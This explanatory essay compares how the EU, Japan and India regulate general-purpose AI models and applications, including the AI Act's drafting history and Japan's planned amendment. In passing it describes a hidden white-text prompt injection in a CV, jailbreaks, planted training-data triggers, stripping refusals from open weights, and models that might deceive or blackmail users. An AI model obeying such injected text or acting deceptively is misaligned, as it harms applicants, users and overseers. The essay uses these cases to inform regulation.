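# Regulating general-purpose and high-performance AI models alongside application-level rules: the EU and Japanese approaches compared

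## Models, applications and the rules that apply to each

Application-level rules set duties for particular uses of artificial intelligence, such as hiring, lending or medical diagnosis. Model-level rules set duties for whoever makes or supplies the underlying AI model, however it is later used. The European Union has both kinds in one statute, the AI Act of 2024. Japan has so far relied on existing statutes, voluntary guidelines and a 2025 law without penalties. In November 2026, its government outlined a bill that would put safety duties on providers of the most capable AI. India leaves applications to its existing laws and regulators, and has no binding rules for models themselves.

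The choice matters because one model is usually used in many products, and several companies stand between the people who trained it and the people it affects. Each company knows and controls different things.

### From the developer to the employer

To train a large language model, a laboratory starts with a network of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the network predicts text well. The trained network is the AI model. On its own, it is a large file of numbers and of no use to an employer. An AI system, or application, combines the model with an interface and usually with instructions, filters and links to other software. The recitals of the AI Act likewise describe a model as an essential component of an AI system but not a system on its own.

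The laboratory sells access to its model over the internet. A software company with forty staff, none of whom has trained a large model, builds a recruitment tool on it. For each applicant, the tool sends the model the CV, the job advertisement and a written instruction about what to look for. The model returns a score with a short justification, and the tool shows the customer a ranked list. A supermarket chain buys a subscription, and its personnel department uses the ranking to decide which of 3,000 applicants to interview.

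Under the AI Act, a provider develops a model or a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether for money or free. The laboratory is the provider of the model, and the software company is the provider of the system. The software company is also a downstream provider because it builds someone else's model into its own product. The supermarket chain is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

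These roles depend on what a company does in a given case, so one company can have several. If the laboratory also sells a chatbot under its own brand, it is the provider of both a model and a system. If the supermarket's programmers build a ranking tool on the laboratory's model, the supermarket becomes a provider as well as a deployer.

The laboratory's model can also translate, write computer code and summarise medical notes. The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do such a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many different systems. A small network trained only to match CVs to job advertisements would not qualify, and the AI Act would regulate it only as part of the recruitment tool that uses it.

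Other governments divide the chain differently. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by a committee appointed by India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, sort the participants into developers, deployers and users, working at the layers of data centre, model and application. The committee adds that regulators do not fully understand many of the relationships between them. In Japan, the panel drafting the new bill uses the term "AI service providers" for those who offer information-processing services that use AI. That wording covers a laboratory through the service it sells, whereas the AI Act attaches duties to the model itself.

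### What each kind of rule can catch

Suppose a supermarket's recruitment tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men for warehouse jobs. A rule on the use of AI in recruitment applies at the point where this harm occurs. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use, along with exam scoring and credit scoring. The Commission reasons that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so they cannot easily tell whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage. Such a rule can require the software company to test the tool's rankings before selling it, and require the supermarket to keep a competent person in charge of the decision.

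The laboratory is badly placed to do either. It may not know that the supermarket exists. The fault may also lie with the software company, which may have instructed the model to prefer candidates who resemble past successful hires, most of whom were men. The same model in a spelling checker would raise no question about hiring. A government can also forbid a use outright. If the software company added a feature that read employees' emotions from their faces, the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces would apply.

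A stranger with a stolen credit card might open an account at the same laboratory and ask the model to find a way into a hospital's computer network. This case involves no recruitment tool, employer or regulated use. The stranger is already ignoring the criminal law against intrusion, so another rule on use would achieve little. The laboratory, however, could have measured before release how good its model is at breaking into networks, trained it to refuse, and monitored its accounts for requests like this one. A legal duty to take these steps has to fall on the laboratory and apply whatever the model is for, because no honest company would declare the dangerous use.

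Help with a biological weapon has the same structure, as does a model behaving in a way its maker did not expect. The Japanese panel has confined its proposal to roughly these cases: misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) terrorism, and unexpected behaviour, where the result is grave disruption to society. It would leave other risks to existing statutes and guidelines, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), a news report on the panel's draft of 18 November.

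Application-level rules cannot fully address some faults in the underlying model. For example, a job applicant hides a line of white text in a CV telling the model to rank them first, and the model obeys. A rule on recruitment tools can hold the software company responsible for the bad ranking, and the company can start filtering CVs for hidden text. But it cannot retrain the model, and every other product that uses the model has the same weakness, including those that read invoices or insurance claims. The laboratory that developed the model could reduce the weakness in all of these products at once. Without a rule on the model, the laboratory's contracts and goodwill determine whether it does so and whether it tells customers what its own tests found. How far such cases justify regulating the model is disputed.

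### Training compute and open weights

Model-level rules need some way to pick out the models they cover, since most models are small, specialised and harmless. One common yardstick is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A rule of thumb gives the approximate figure for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

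A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token that a model reads in training, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would finish the training in about 18 days. The model would fall a little short of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk and belongs in the class with extra safety duties. The figure counts only the computation used to make the model, so using the finished tool to rank another thousand CVs does not add to it.

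It also matters how the model reaches its users. The laboratory in the example keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can see incoming requests, cut off a customer, or replace the model with a corrected version overnight. Another laboratory might release an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run it. The software company could then run the model on its own machines and train it further on past job applications without sending anybody's CV to an outside firm, which is an attraction in recruitment. But the laboratory cannot monitor or recall the copies, and a skilled user can train away the refusals it built in. Most of what a regulator might want from the maker of an open-weight model therefore has to happen before publication.

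### Hard law and soft law

Hard law consists of binding rules backed by sanctions, such as fines or orders. Soft law is guidance that a company can ignore without breaking the law. Governments often combine the two. For example, the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but model providers can follow it to show that they meet compulsory duties in the AI Act.

Japan's AI law of May 2025, usually called the AI Promotion Act, is a statute that works much like a guideline. In *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, finds only one direct obligation on businesses, to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. Such duties are common in Japanese legislation and are not binding, and the law sets no penalty for breaching this one, though companies may still follow it. In *日本の AI 法制* (2026), the law firm One Asia Lawyers warns companies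 against concluding that they need do nothing. Two sets of official guidelines cover what the law leaves out, and the firm regards them as the working code of conduct for business.

### The instruments in force and in preparation

The table lists the main instruments and where each stood on 5 December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | What it acts on | Legal force | Date or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
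| EU | AI Act, bans | Uses | Binding | Eight bans since February 2025; a ninth from December 2026 |
| EU | AI Act, high-risk rules | Uses | Binding once they apply | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring |
| EU | AI Act, Chapter V | General-purpose models | Binding | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | AI policy in general | Statute without penalties | Fully in force since 1 September 2025 |
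| Japan | Government AI guidelines | Development and use of AI | Voluntary | 19 December 2025 and 31 March 2026 |
| Japan | Amendment to the AI Promotion Act | Providers of high-performance AI | Binding if enacted | Outlined on 27 November 2026; no reported submission to the Diet |
| India | AI governance guidelines | Mainly applications | Voluntary | November 2025 |

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and, as the latest addition, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The next level covers high-risk uses, which carry most of the detailed duties. Chapter V sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises. In the recruitment chain, the laboratory already has enforceable duties for its model, but the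 software company and the supermarket have another year before the high-risk rules apply to the tool that ranks applicants. The EU postponed those rules in the AI Omnibus, the package of amendments that also added the ninth ban.

In Japan, by contrast, a government advisory body, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, recommended in February 2025 combining laws and guidelines, and relying on existing statutes for particular sectors. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act that May. A Cabinet Office working group began drafting a revision on 28 October 2026, and the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill on 27 November. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), the bill would strengthen the state's powers, introduce penalties and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. The news agency understands the bill to be aimed at OpenAI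 and Anthropic.

*AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the working group's draft of 11 November would cover operators of AI with performance at or above a certain level. "High-performance AI" is short for this, and the government has not yet set the level. If the bill follows the working group's drafts, it could cover the laboratory in the example, provided its model is capable enough and people in Japan use it. The software company probably would not have the same duties. 日本時事新聞 reports that the draft of 18 November gives the safety work to the upstream provider and urges caution about repeating it for firms that only build in an AI already subject to the law. The government wants to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament, but no news report up to 5 December 2026 records a submission.

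India's committee prefers to govern the applications of AI through the regulators of each sector, "and not to regulate the underlying technology itself". It thinks India does not need a separate AI law at this stage because existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer protection, together with the civil and criminal codes, can deal with many of the risks. An Indian version of the supermarket would be subject to those general laws, and the laboratory would have no binding duties for the model itself. However, the committee expects that some voluntary measures may become mandatory as the industry matures, and its long-term plan includes drafting new laws as risks and capabilities emerge.

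## The case for and against regulating the model itself

The case for regulating the model itself rests on five claims that are easy to confuse: a fault in one model spreads to many products, only the developer can find and fix it, some misuse involves no regulated business, sector laws apply too late, and checking a model once costs less than checking thousands of products built on it. These claims support different duties, and some are much stronger than others.

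### One fault, many products

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes a hypothetical AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and public agencies use. Users might get the model to bypass its safeguards (jailbreaking). Text that the model processes from the internet might contain hidden instructions, like the white text in the CV. Someone might also have planted messages in the training data that make the model malfunction when a trigger appears months later. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that any one of these attacks could make countless systems fail, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe on its own.

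The claim holds only for faults that remain after other companies adapt the model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that instructions and further training can make one model behave very differently, even on apparently the same task. A model that ranks men and women evenly in the laboratory's tests may stop doing so once the software company adds its own instructions. Planted triggers and hidden-text attacks are better examples of lasting faults, because those weaknesses come with the model.

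### What the developer knows and can change

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone else could deal with a fault common to many products as well as the model's developer could, which is a reason to make the developer responsible for it. Training produces a model's dangerous tendencies, and users can do little to detect them afterwards. If a model might deceive or blackmail the person using it, a rule addressed to that person makes little sense. The forty-person software company is only slightly better placed, because it saw neither the training data nor the laboratory's internal tests. Wang and colleagues, who are sceptical of model-level rules, accept that developers keep access to the core components and have great influence over the firms that depend on them.

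But the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses. Wang and colleagues contrast such models with older, task-specific AI, whose developers often worked alongside the customer and knew the purpose from the start. The law is usually reluctant to hold people liable for harm they could not foresee. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by telephone.

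The same separation makes testing harder. For a tool that predicts loan defaults, a tester can set aside past loans, run the tool on them and count its mistakes. A general-purpose model has no single task to score, so testers use benchmarks, often sets of multiple-choice questions, that may differ greatly from what people use the model for. Wang and colleagues apply this criticism to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues argue that developers can misjudge where harm arises because such an assessment leaves out the users and organisations involved.

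That criticism is convincing for hiring, where the harm is a pattern of decisions that does not exist until an employer uses the tool. It is weaker for a capability such as finding unknown flaws in software. The laboratory can test the model on that task directly, and the result depends less on whose product uses the model, although extra tools can raise the score. The developer's knowledge therefore supports a duty to test for capabilities that show in the model itself, and a duty to tell downstream companies the results. The second duty is fairly uncontroversial, since even the governments that opposed model-level rules in 2023 wanted developers to publish information about their models.

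### Misuse, and the months before release

The claim about misuse, as in the case of the stranger and the hospital's network, seems the hardest to answer, because criminal law usually applies only after the damage is done.

The best reply is that governments can block misuse at other points. Wang and colleagues describe a "risk chain" for biological weapons, in which somebody forms a malicious intention, finds a biological idea, turns it into data such as a pathogen's genome, makes the live organism, tests it and releases it. Each step needs knowledge, equipment or materials, so governments can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers and secure laboratories. They think these physical barriers probably hold even if AI makes the information easier to obtain, though they warn that AI might find methods that use materials nobody controls. A government with a limited budget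 might do more good by screening orders than by testing models.

The reply works less well for cyberattacks. An intruder needs a computer and a connection, and nobody screens orders for those.

Sector laws also tend to apply only once somebody sells or uses a product, so they cover little of what happens while a laboratory is training a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model whose aims differ from its developer's. The developer might use it to train successor models or to monitor its own cybersecurity, and the fault could spread through the company before any customer saw the model.

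A model-level rule closes this gap only if its drafters write it to do so. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, explains that the Act generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some duties still cover that period. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. The provider must also document training and testing, and its risk assessment must include risks that stem from development. The Commission considers early notice feasible because developers reserve computing power well in advance. These duties apply only to models that the developer intends to put on the market, so they do not cover the case that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan most.

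### Checking once

Caputo (2025) makes an economic case for regulating the model itself. If new capabilities come from training at great scale, a regulator can track the few companies that do it, roughly predict what their next models will be able to do, and leave users alone. The burden then falls on the firms best able to bear it. Caputo adds that the pattern of larger training runs producing predictable new capabilities may be ending.

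How much an upstream check saves depends on how much downstream work it replaces. Suppose that *n* companies build products on a model and each would spend *c* on testing. An upstream check costs *F* and lets each company skip a share *s* of its own tests. The check pays for itself when

n × s × c > F

In an example with invented figures, 3,000 products each need €20,000 of testing, or €60 million in total, and an upstream check costs €5 million. The check is worthwhile if it replaces more than about 8% of the downstream testing. It plausibly could for hidden-text attacks, but it might replace almost no testing for bias in hiring, because the software company still has to test the rankings it produces with its own instructions.

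Rules on use can multiply costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, banking, insurance and other services. The bill's definition of a decision included minor steps towards a major one, so an employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The warning is fair, but much of the trouble comes from one careless definition, which a legislature could narrow.

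Upstream checks on models are also not enough on their own. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) treats regulation as a game between the creator of a general model and the developer of an application, and identifies risks in regulating only one of them. Safety requirements for model creators alone may give a "free pass" to application developers who make money from dangerous uses, while enforcement against application developers alone may miss the largest firms, which have the most influence over where the technology goes. The saving from upstream checks is a reason to divide the work between model creators and application developers, but a poor reason to exempt all application developers.

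### Does the harm lie in the use?

Many opponents of model-level rules begin by observing that a model does nothing until somebody uses it. Wang and colleagues carefully defend this view in a paper they presented at a computer science and law conference in March 2026. Tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening raise similar worries about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model can do those jobs too, but it can also write children's stories that may be unsuitable for children, legal documents that may contain invented facts, and computer code that may have security holes. A single rule for the model would have to ignore what makes each of these uses worrying and rely on technical features, such as the model's size or the computation that went into it. They argue that the result is regulation that is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".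 India's committee similarly prefers to govern applications.

One objection to rules on use is that they require legislators to list the dangerous uses beforehand. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this will get harder as models become more general, and that rules written around today's uses may also outlaw good uses nobody has thought of yet.

Wang and colleagues supply a better answer themselves, because they allow exceptions. A government may regulate by technical properties, they write, if three conditions hold:

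- Rules that ignore the technology are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the technology itself.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

Bias in hiring does not meet the first condition, because a rule on recruitment tools can address it. Help with a biological weapon arguably meets the first two. Wang and colleagues compare catastrophic risks of this kind with nuclear safety, where governments control the technology without waiting for an accident. On the third condition, they want regulators to weigh the protection against the loss to biological research.

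The two camps therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. A reader could accept all of Wang and colleagues' objections to model-level rules and still support a short law on cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons, which is roughly what the Japanese working group has drafted. It is harder to decide how many other risks such a law should cover.

### Ageing cut-offs and fixed costs

A model-level rule must define which models it covers, and developers may look for ways to fall outside that definition. Wang and colleagues point to the EU's regulation of genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained crops with similar commercial traits and possibly equal or greater risks. AI developers could similarly avoid a compute threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training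 compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

The EU's legislators expected the compute threshold to become outdated. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls it an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with other measures of capability. The Commission can also designate a model individually. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the Commission can amend the thresholds itself, whereas California's SB 53, another law on advanced models, requires only an annual reassessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that governments lack the technical expertise to update thresholds, and that even an up-to-date compute threshold would be a poor proxy. They may well be right, but that would justify finding a better proxy rather than leaving models unregulated.

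Another concern is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. A compliance file that costs €500,000 takes 10% of the revenue of a firm earning €5 million and 0.01% of the revenue of one earning €5 billion. In a September lobbying paper, Microsoft (2023) warned that Parliament's "one-size-fits-all approach" could put insurmountable barriers in front of open-source developers, and asked for exemptions for models that nobody deploys commercially. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, not a typical small developer, but that doesn't change the difference in relative cost.

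Legislators can answer much of this objection by exempting small firms and applying the heavy duties only to the largest models. In its questions and answers, the Commission estimated that training a model at the EU's threshold costs tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models at the time. It also expected small companies to have simpler ways to comply. Developers of open-source models do not have to supply the standard documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. This protection weakens if the threshold stays the same while computing gets cheaper. If the cost of a given amount of training halved every year, a model that costs €40 million to train would cost €5 million after three years.

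Far more small companies buy models than build them. If the developer has no duty to document its model, a forty-person software company that buys the model has to investigate it alone or bargain for the information with a supplier many times its size. A documentation requirement that burdens a small developer may therefore help a small customer.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of the case for regulating upstream of applications, but they object to using the model to trigger duties and propose regulating the company instead. A "covered frontier developer" would be anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could count only spending on computing power.

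One argument for regulating the company rather than the model draws on banking. Once a drug company has shipped a batch of pills, little that it does later can make those pills more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's internal processes can quickly make a sound product risky. US law accordingly regulates drugs largely product by product, and many financial firms according to characteristics such as size. An AI laboratory looks more like a bank because it keeps changing its models and runs them on its own servers.

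Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A rival state might steal the laboratory's algorithmic secrets and use them to train its own powerful model. A badly vetted employee might sabotage safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee that was meant to prevent both. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a much weaker model that does. Tests of each model alone could look reassuring even if the two were dangerous in combination.

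The proposal would also avoid having to define a new model. If a developer must file a report for each new model, somebody has to decide when a model is new, which is hard because laboratories constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models. Under an entity-based rule, the developer would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying. It might also have to disclose major decisions between reports.

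Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. They reply, persuasively, that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might not work, so they recommend investing heavily in making infrastructure resilient.

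The Commission estimates that a company could spend tens of millions of euros, a small fraction of $1 billion, to train a model that meets the EU threshold. The AI Act would cover that company, but the entity-based rule would not.

The two approaches differ less in what they require. The EU already requires companies that provide systemic-risk models to manage risks and maintain cybersecurity. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves see a mixture as a possible intermediate step, in which a developer that had trained at least one model above a compute threshold would take on duties for all its risky activities. Regulating the company has also gained support in the United States. According to an article in Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers.

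The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) is wary of fixing responsibility on one company in the AI supply chain. It accepts that naming one responsible company before a product goes on sale avoids duplicated work. But it thinks rigid roles make it harder to deal with unforeseen harms that appear later, and it wants the law to hold every company in the chain accountable at that stage.

### From intended uses to two tiers

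The EU tried several of these positions in under three years. The Commission's draft of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended purpose, so a CV-ranking tool would count as high-risk and a spelling checker would not. General-purpose models did not appear in it. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so it is awkward to classify this way.

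The member states' governments noticed the problem first but put off dealing with most of it. On 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council of the EU proposed in *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) that some of the high-risk requirements apply to general-purpose AI that companies might build into high-risk systems. A later implementing act would specify how, after a consultation and an impact assessment. The Council's approach would still cover general-purpose AI only because of its possible high-risk uses.

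ChatGPT made that hard to sustain. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments with a new Article 28b, which set duties for "foundation models", its name for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, published before the vote, called these duties perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. The duties applied however a model was used, but Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explained that foundation models were not automatically classed as high-risk.

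The three largest member states then tried to remove those duties. Euractiv (2023) reported on 10 November that French opposition, backed by Germany and Italy, had put the entire law at risk. Members of Parliament had walked out of a meeting with the Council over foundation models, according to IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper in which they wrote that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

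Germany, France and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, documents that describe what a model can do and where its limits are. The cards would also cover intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. There would be no sanctions at first, and later ones would follow only repeated breaches. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that to compete in the top AI league, "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology", according to the Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report. A parliamentary official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war".

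The joint paper argued that harm comes from use and, separately, that voluntary commitments would be enough to begin with. If the three governments had fully believed the first argument, they would have had little reason to ask model developers for bias studies. Later experience counts against the second. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* finds that, over two years, each of the three leading developers retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no external standard prevented this. ARI is a US advocacy group that campaigns for binding rules, so it is a party to the dispute, and retreating from a commitment does not prove that anyone was harmed. Still, a regulator that relied on those commitments would have had no power to enforce them.

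Negotiators reached the compromise in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December 2023. Spain, then chairing the Council, had favoured a graduated approach, with stricter rules for the highest-impact models. The Commission sought a compromise between this approach and the joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, the negotiators kept the codes, but to supplement binding rules instead of replacing them. Parliament and Council agreed on the whole law on 8 December.

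The deal set two tiers of duties, which the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists. Providers of all general-purpose models would draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish summaries of their training content. Providers of high-impact models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders. They could rely on codes of practice to comply until European standards were ready. France, Germany and Italy had preferred such codes to binding rules for model developers, but failed to keep those rules out of the law.

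### The reasons in the recitals

The EU's duties for all general-purpose models rest mainly on what the developer knows. The reasoning is in the law's recitals, the numbered opening paragraphs in which legislators give their reasons. *Recital 101*, on the European Commission's website, gives model providers a particular responsibility because many other companies may build systems on their models. Those companies need to understand a model both to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties. The first-tier duties therefore exist partly to make application-level rules workable, which fits fairly well with the view that harm arises in use.

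The EU's case for the upper tier rests on the severity of the risks and the reach of the model. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists bias, disinformation and harm to privacy, and here the EU differs from Wang and colleagues. Application-level rules can deal with at least some bias, so under Wang and colleagues' first condition, bias should not be a reason to regulate the model. The legislators answer this only indirectly, by stating that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. If half of Europe's employers used the same model, a slight bias in it would affect a great many people, even if each employer's tool looked acceptable on its own.

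EU legislators wanted models evaluated before they first go on the market and their risks addressed throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, this applies whether the provider supplies the model alone or inside a product. However, the legislators conceded in recital 111 that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is in use, which supports sceptics of testing before release. Early tests can still be useful, but passing them settles less than a buyer might suppose.

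Policymakers admitted to MLex that they had developed the model rules hastily in the final weeks of negotiation, according to *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down the value chain*. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University who supports regulating general-purpose AI, sees the effects of this haste in the concept of systemic risk, which entered the law late. Carey argues that the term is a placeholder for what legislators did not know, and that it leaves much of its content to be decided by the companies they meant to regulate. Some vagueness was probably unavoidable in a law about dangers that had not yet appeared. Ball and Ramakrishnan even consider helping governments find out what the dangers are to be one of the main purposes of such a law.

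Carey's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the Act addresses systemic risk in models, but people encounter that risk through finished systems. A system outside the high-risk list may escape serious oversight. If a small company built a companion chatbot on someone else's model and attracted fifty million users, its main duty would be to tell them that they are talking to a machine, unless the chatbot fell within a listed use. The duty to assess systemic risk would stay with the laboratory that supplied the model.

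## Japan's 2025 law and why it is being revised

Japan's government discussed binding rules for developers of powerful AI models in 2024, a year before parliament passed its first AI law. It then settled for guidelines and a law without penalties, but returned to the idea of binding rules in autumn 2026. Three of the five people who wrote the first proposal, in February 2024, now sit on the seven-member working group discussing the new one.

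### The proposals of 2024

*責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024) outlined a "Basic Act on the Promotion of Responsible AI". The four lawyers and one professor who signed it belonged to a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), but they signed as volunteers, so it did not commit the party.

Under their outline, the government would designate certain companies as "specified AI foundation model developers", according to the scale and purpose of their models. A designated developer would have to organise itself to do seven things:

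- test its models in especially risky areas, using outsiders as well as its own staff
- share information about risks with the government and other companies
- protect unreleased weights against theft
- encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI
- publish what its models can and cannot do
- support research on risks to society

The group took the list from eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies had made in the United States, leaving out only a promise to build AI to help address society's greatest challenges. For those companies, the Japanese law would mostly have turned existing promises into legal duties.

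The law would have stated the duties in general terms and left companies or industry bodies to write the detailed standards. Japanese policymakers call this co-regulation, and Japan already used it for large online platforms. Developers would have had to report regularly to the government or to a body such as Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which develops methods for testing AI. After a breach or an incident, officials could have demanded more information and inspected premises. A developer that failed to report or disobeyed an order could have faced fines or criminal penalties, but the group did not specify their size.

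Tonomura and colleagues based their argument on two hypothetical cases. In the first, a company from an emerging economy sells a service in Japan built on its own advanced model. Its home country has joined none of the international agreements on AI, and the Japanese government knows too little about the model's design, training data and security to assess the risk. In the second, a US company normally shares information with Japan voluntarily. After an incident, it deals first with the American and European authorities, which can compel answers, so Japan learns less, and later, while the damage spreads.

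The second case assumed that the United States and Europe would both have binding rules. That was reasonable in February 2024, when EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act and a US presidential order required reports from developers of the largest models. But the US government revoked the order in January 2025, two weeks before Japan's advisory panel finished its work. The panel noted the revocation but did not cite it as a reason for its choice, though the revocation must have made binding rules look less urgent.

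BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, supported the outline's aims and welcomed the role that co-regulation gave the private sector. On the same day, 11 April 2024, the LDP's project team on AI published a strategy with a different emphasis, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (自民党, 2024). It took voluntary action as the basis and added only "the minimum necessary" hard law, under the slogan of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world.

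The government's AI strategy team took up the question in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (AI戦略チーム, 2024), which it presented to the government's AI strategy council on 22 May 2024 (AI戦略会議, 2024). Sanae Takaichi, then minister for science and technology policy and now prime minister, attended the meeting.

The team separated developers from the companies that supply or use AI, and high-impact, high-risk AI from the rest. It advised against regulating developers of low-risk AI, many of whom were start-ups and researchers. It wanted sector laws to govern high-risk uses such as medical devices and self-driving cars. It did not think recruitment needed a new law yet. The officials noted that when employers used AI to screen video interviews, a person still checked the candidates it rejected. They thought new rules would need to be considered once AI replaced human judgement instead of assisting it.

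The team suggested considering whether Japan needed a law, in addition to its guidelines, for developers of high-impact, high-risk AI such as large foundation models. Its reasons resemble the European ones: security and systemic risks, the need to respond to incidents, and the difficulty of controlling risks once a model is used in many products. The law could set basic duties on managing risk and sharing information, and AISI could work out the details with companies.

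The officials also explained why Japan had relied on soft law until then. Japan's population was ageing and its workforce was shrinking, and it hoped that AI would do some of the work. The officials said that legislation takes so long that the technology moves on before a law applies, and that detailed rules of conduct can discourage innovation. They also worried that a government would struggle to enforce a law against developers who ignored it, particularly foreign ones operating online, a concern that came up again in 2026.

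They also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, because officials might not understand the models. They proposed drawing on private companies' expertise when enforcing the rules, which could easily make capture worse. Their better proposal was to gather specialists in AISI.

### The case for guidelines in 2025

An expert study group took over in July 2024. It heard from fifteen researchers, companies and other witnesses, and published a draft for comment at the end of the year. The draft drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 from individuals and 340 from 38 organisations (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果*, 2025). The study group and the strategy council above it issued the final version, *中間とりまとめ* (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, 2025), on 4 February 2025.

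The panel had to deal with both low use of AI in Japan and low trust in the rules governing it. Only 9.1% of individuals had used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. Among companies, 46.8% used it at work, compared with more than 84% in each of the other two countries. In a survey of 17 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

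Low trust could be a reason for low use, and the panel concluded that Japan needed legislation quickly. It also wanted Japan to become the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI, so the legislation could not be burdensome.

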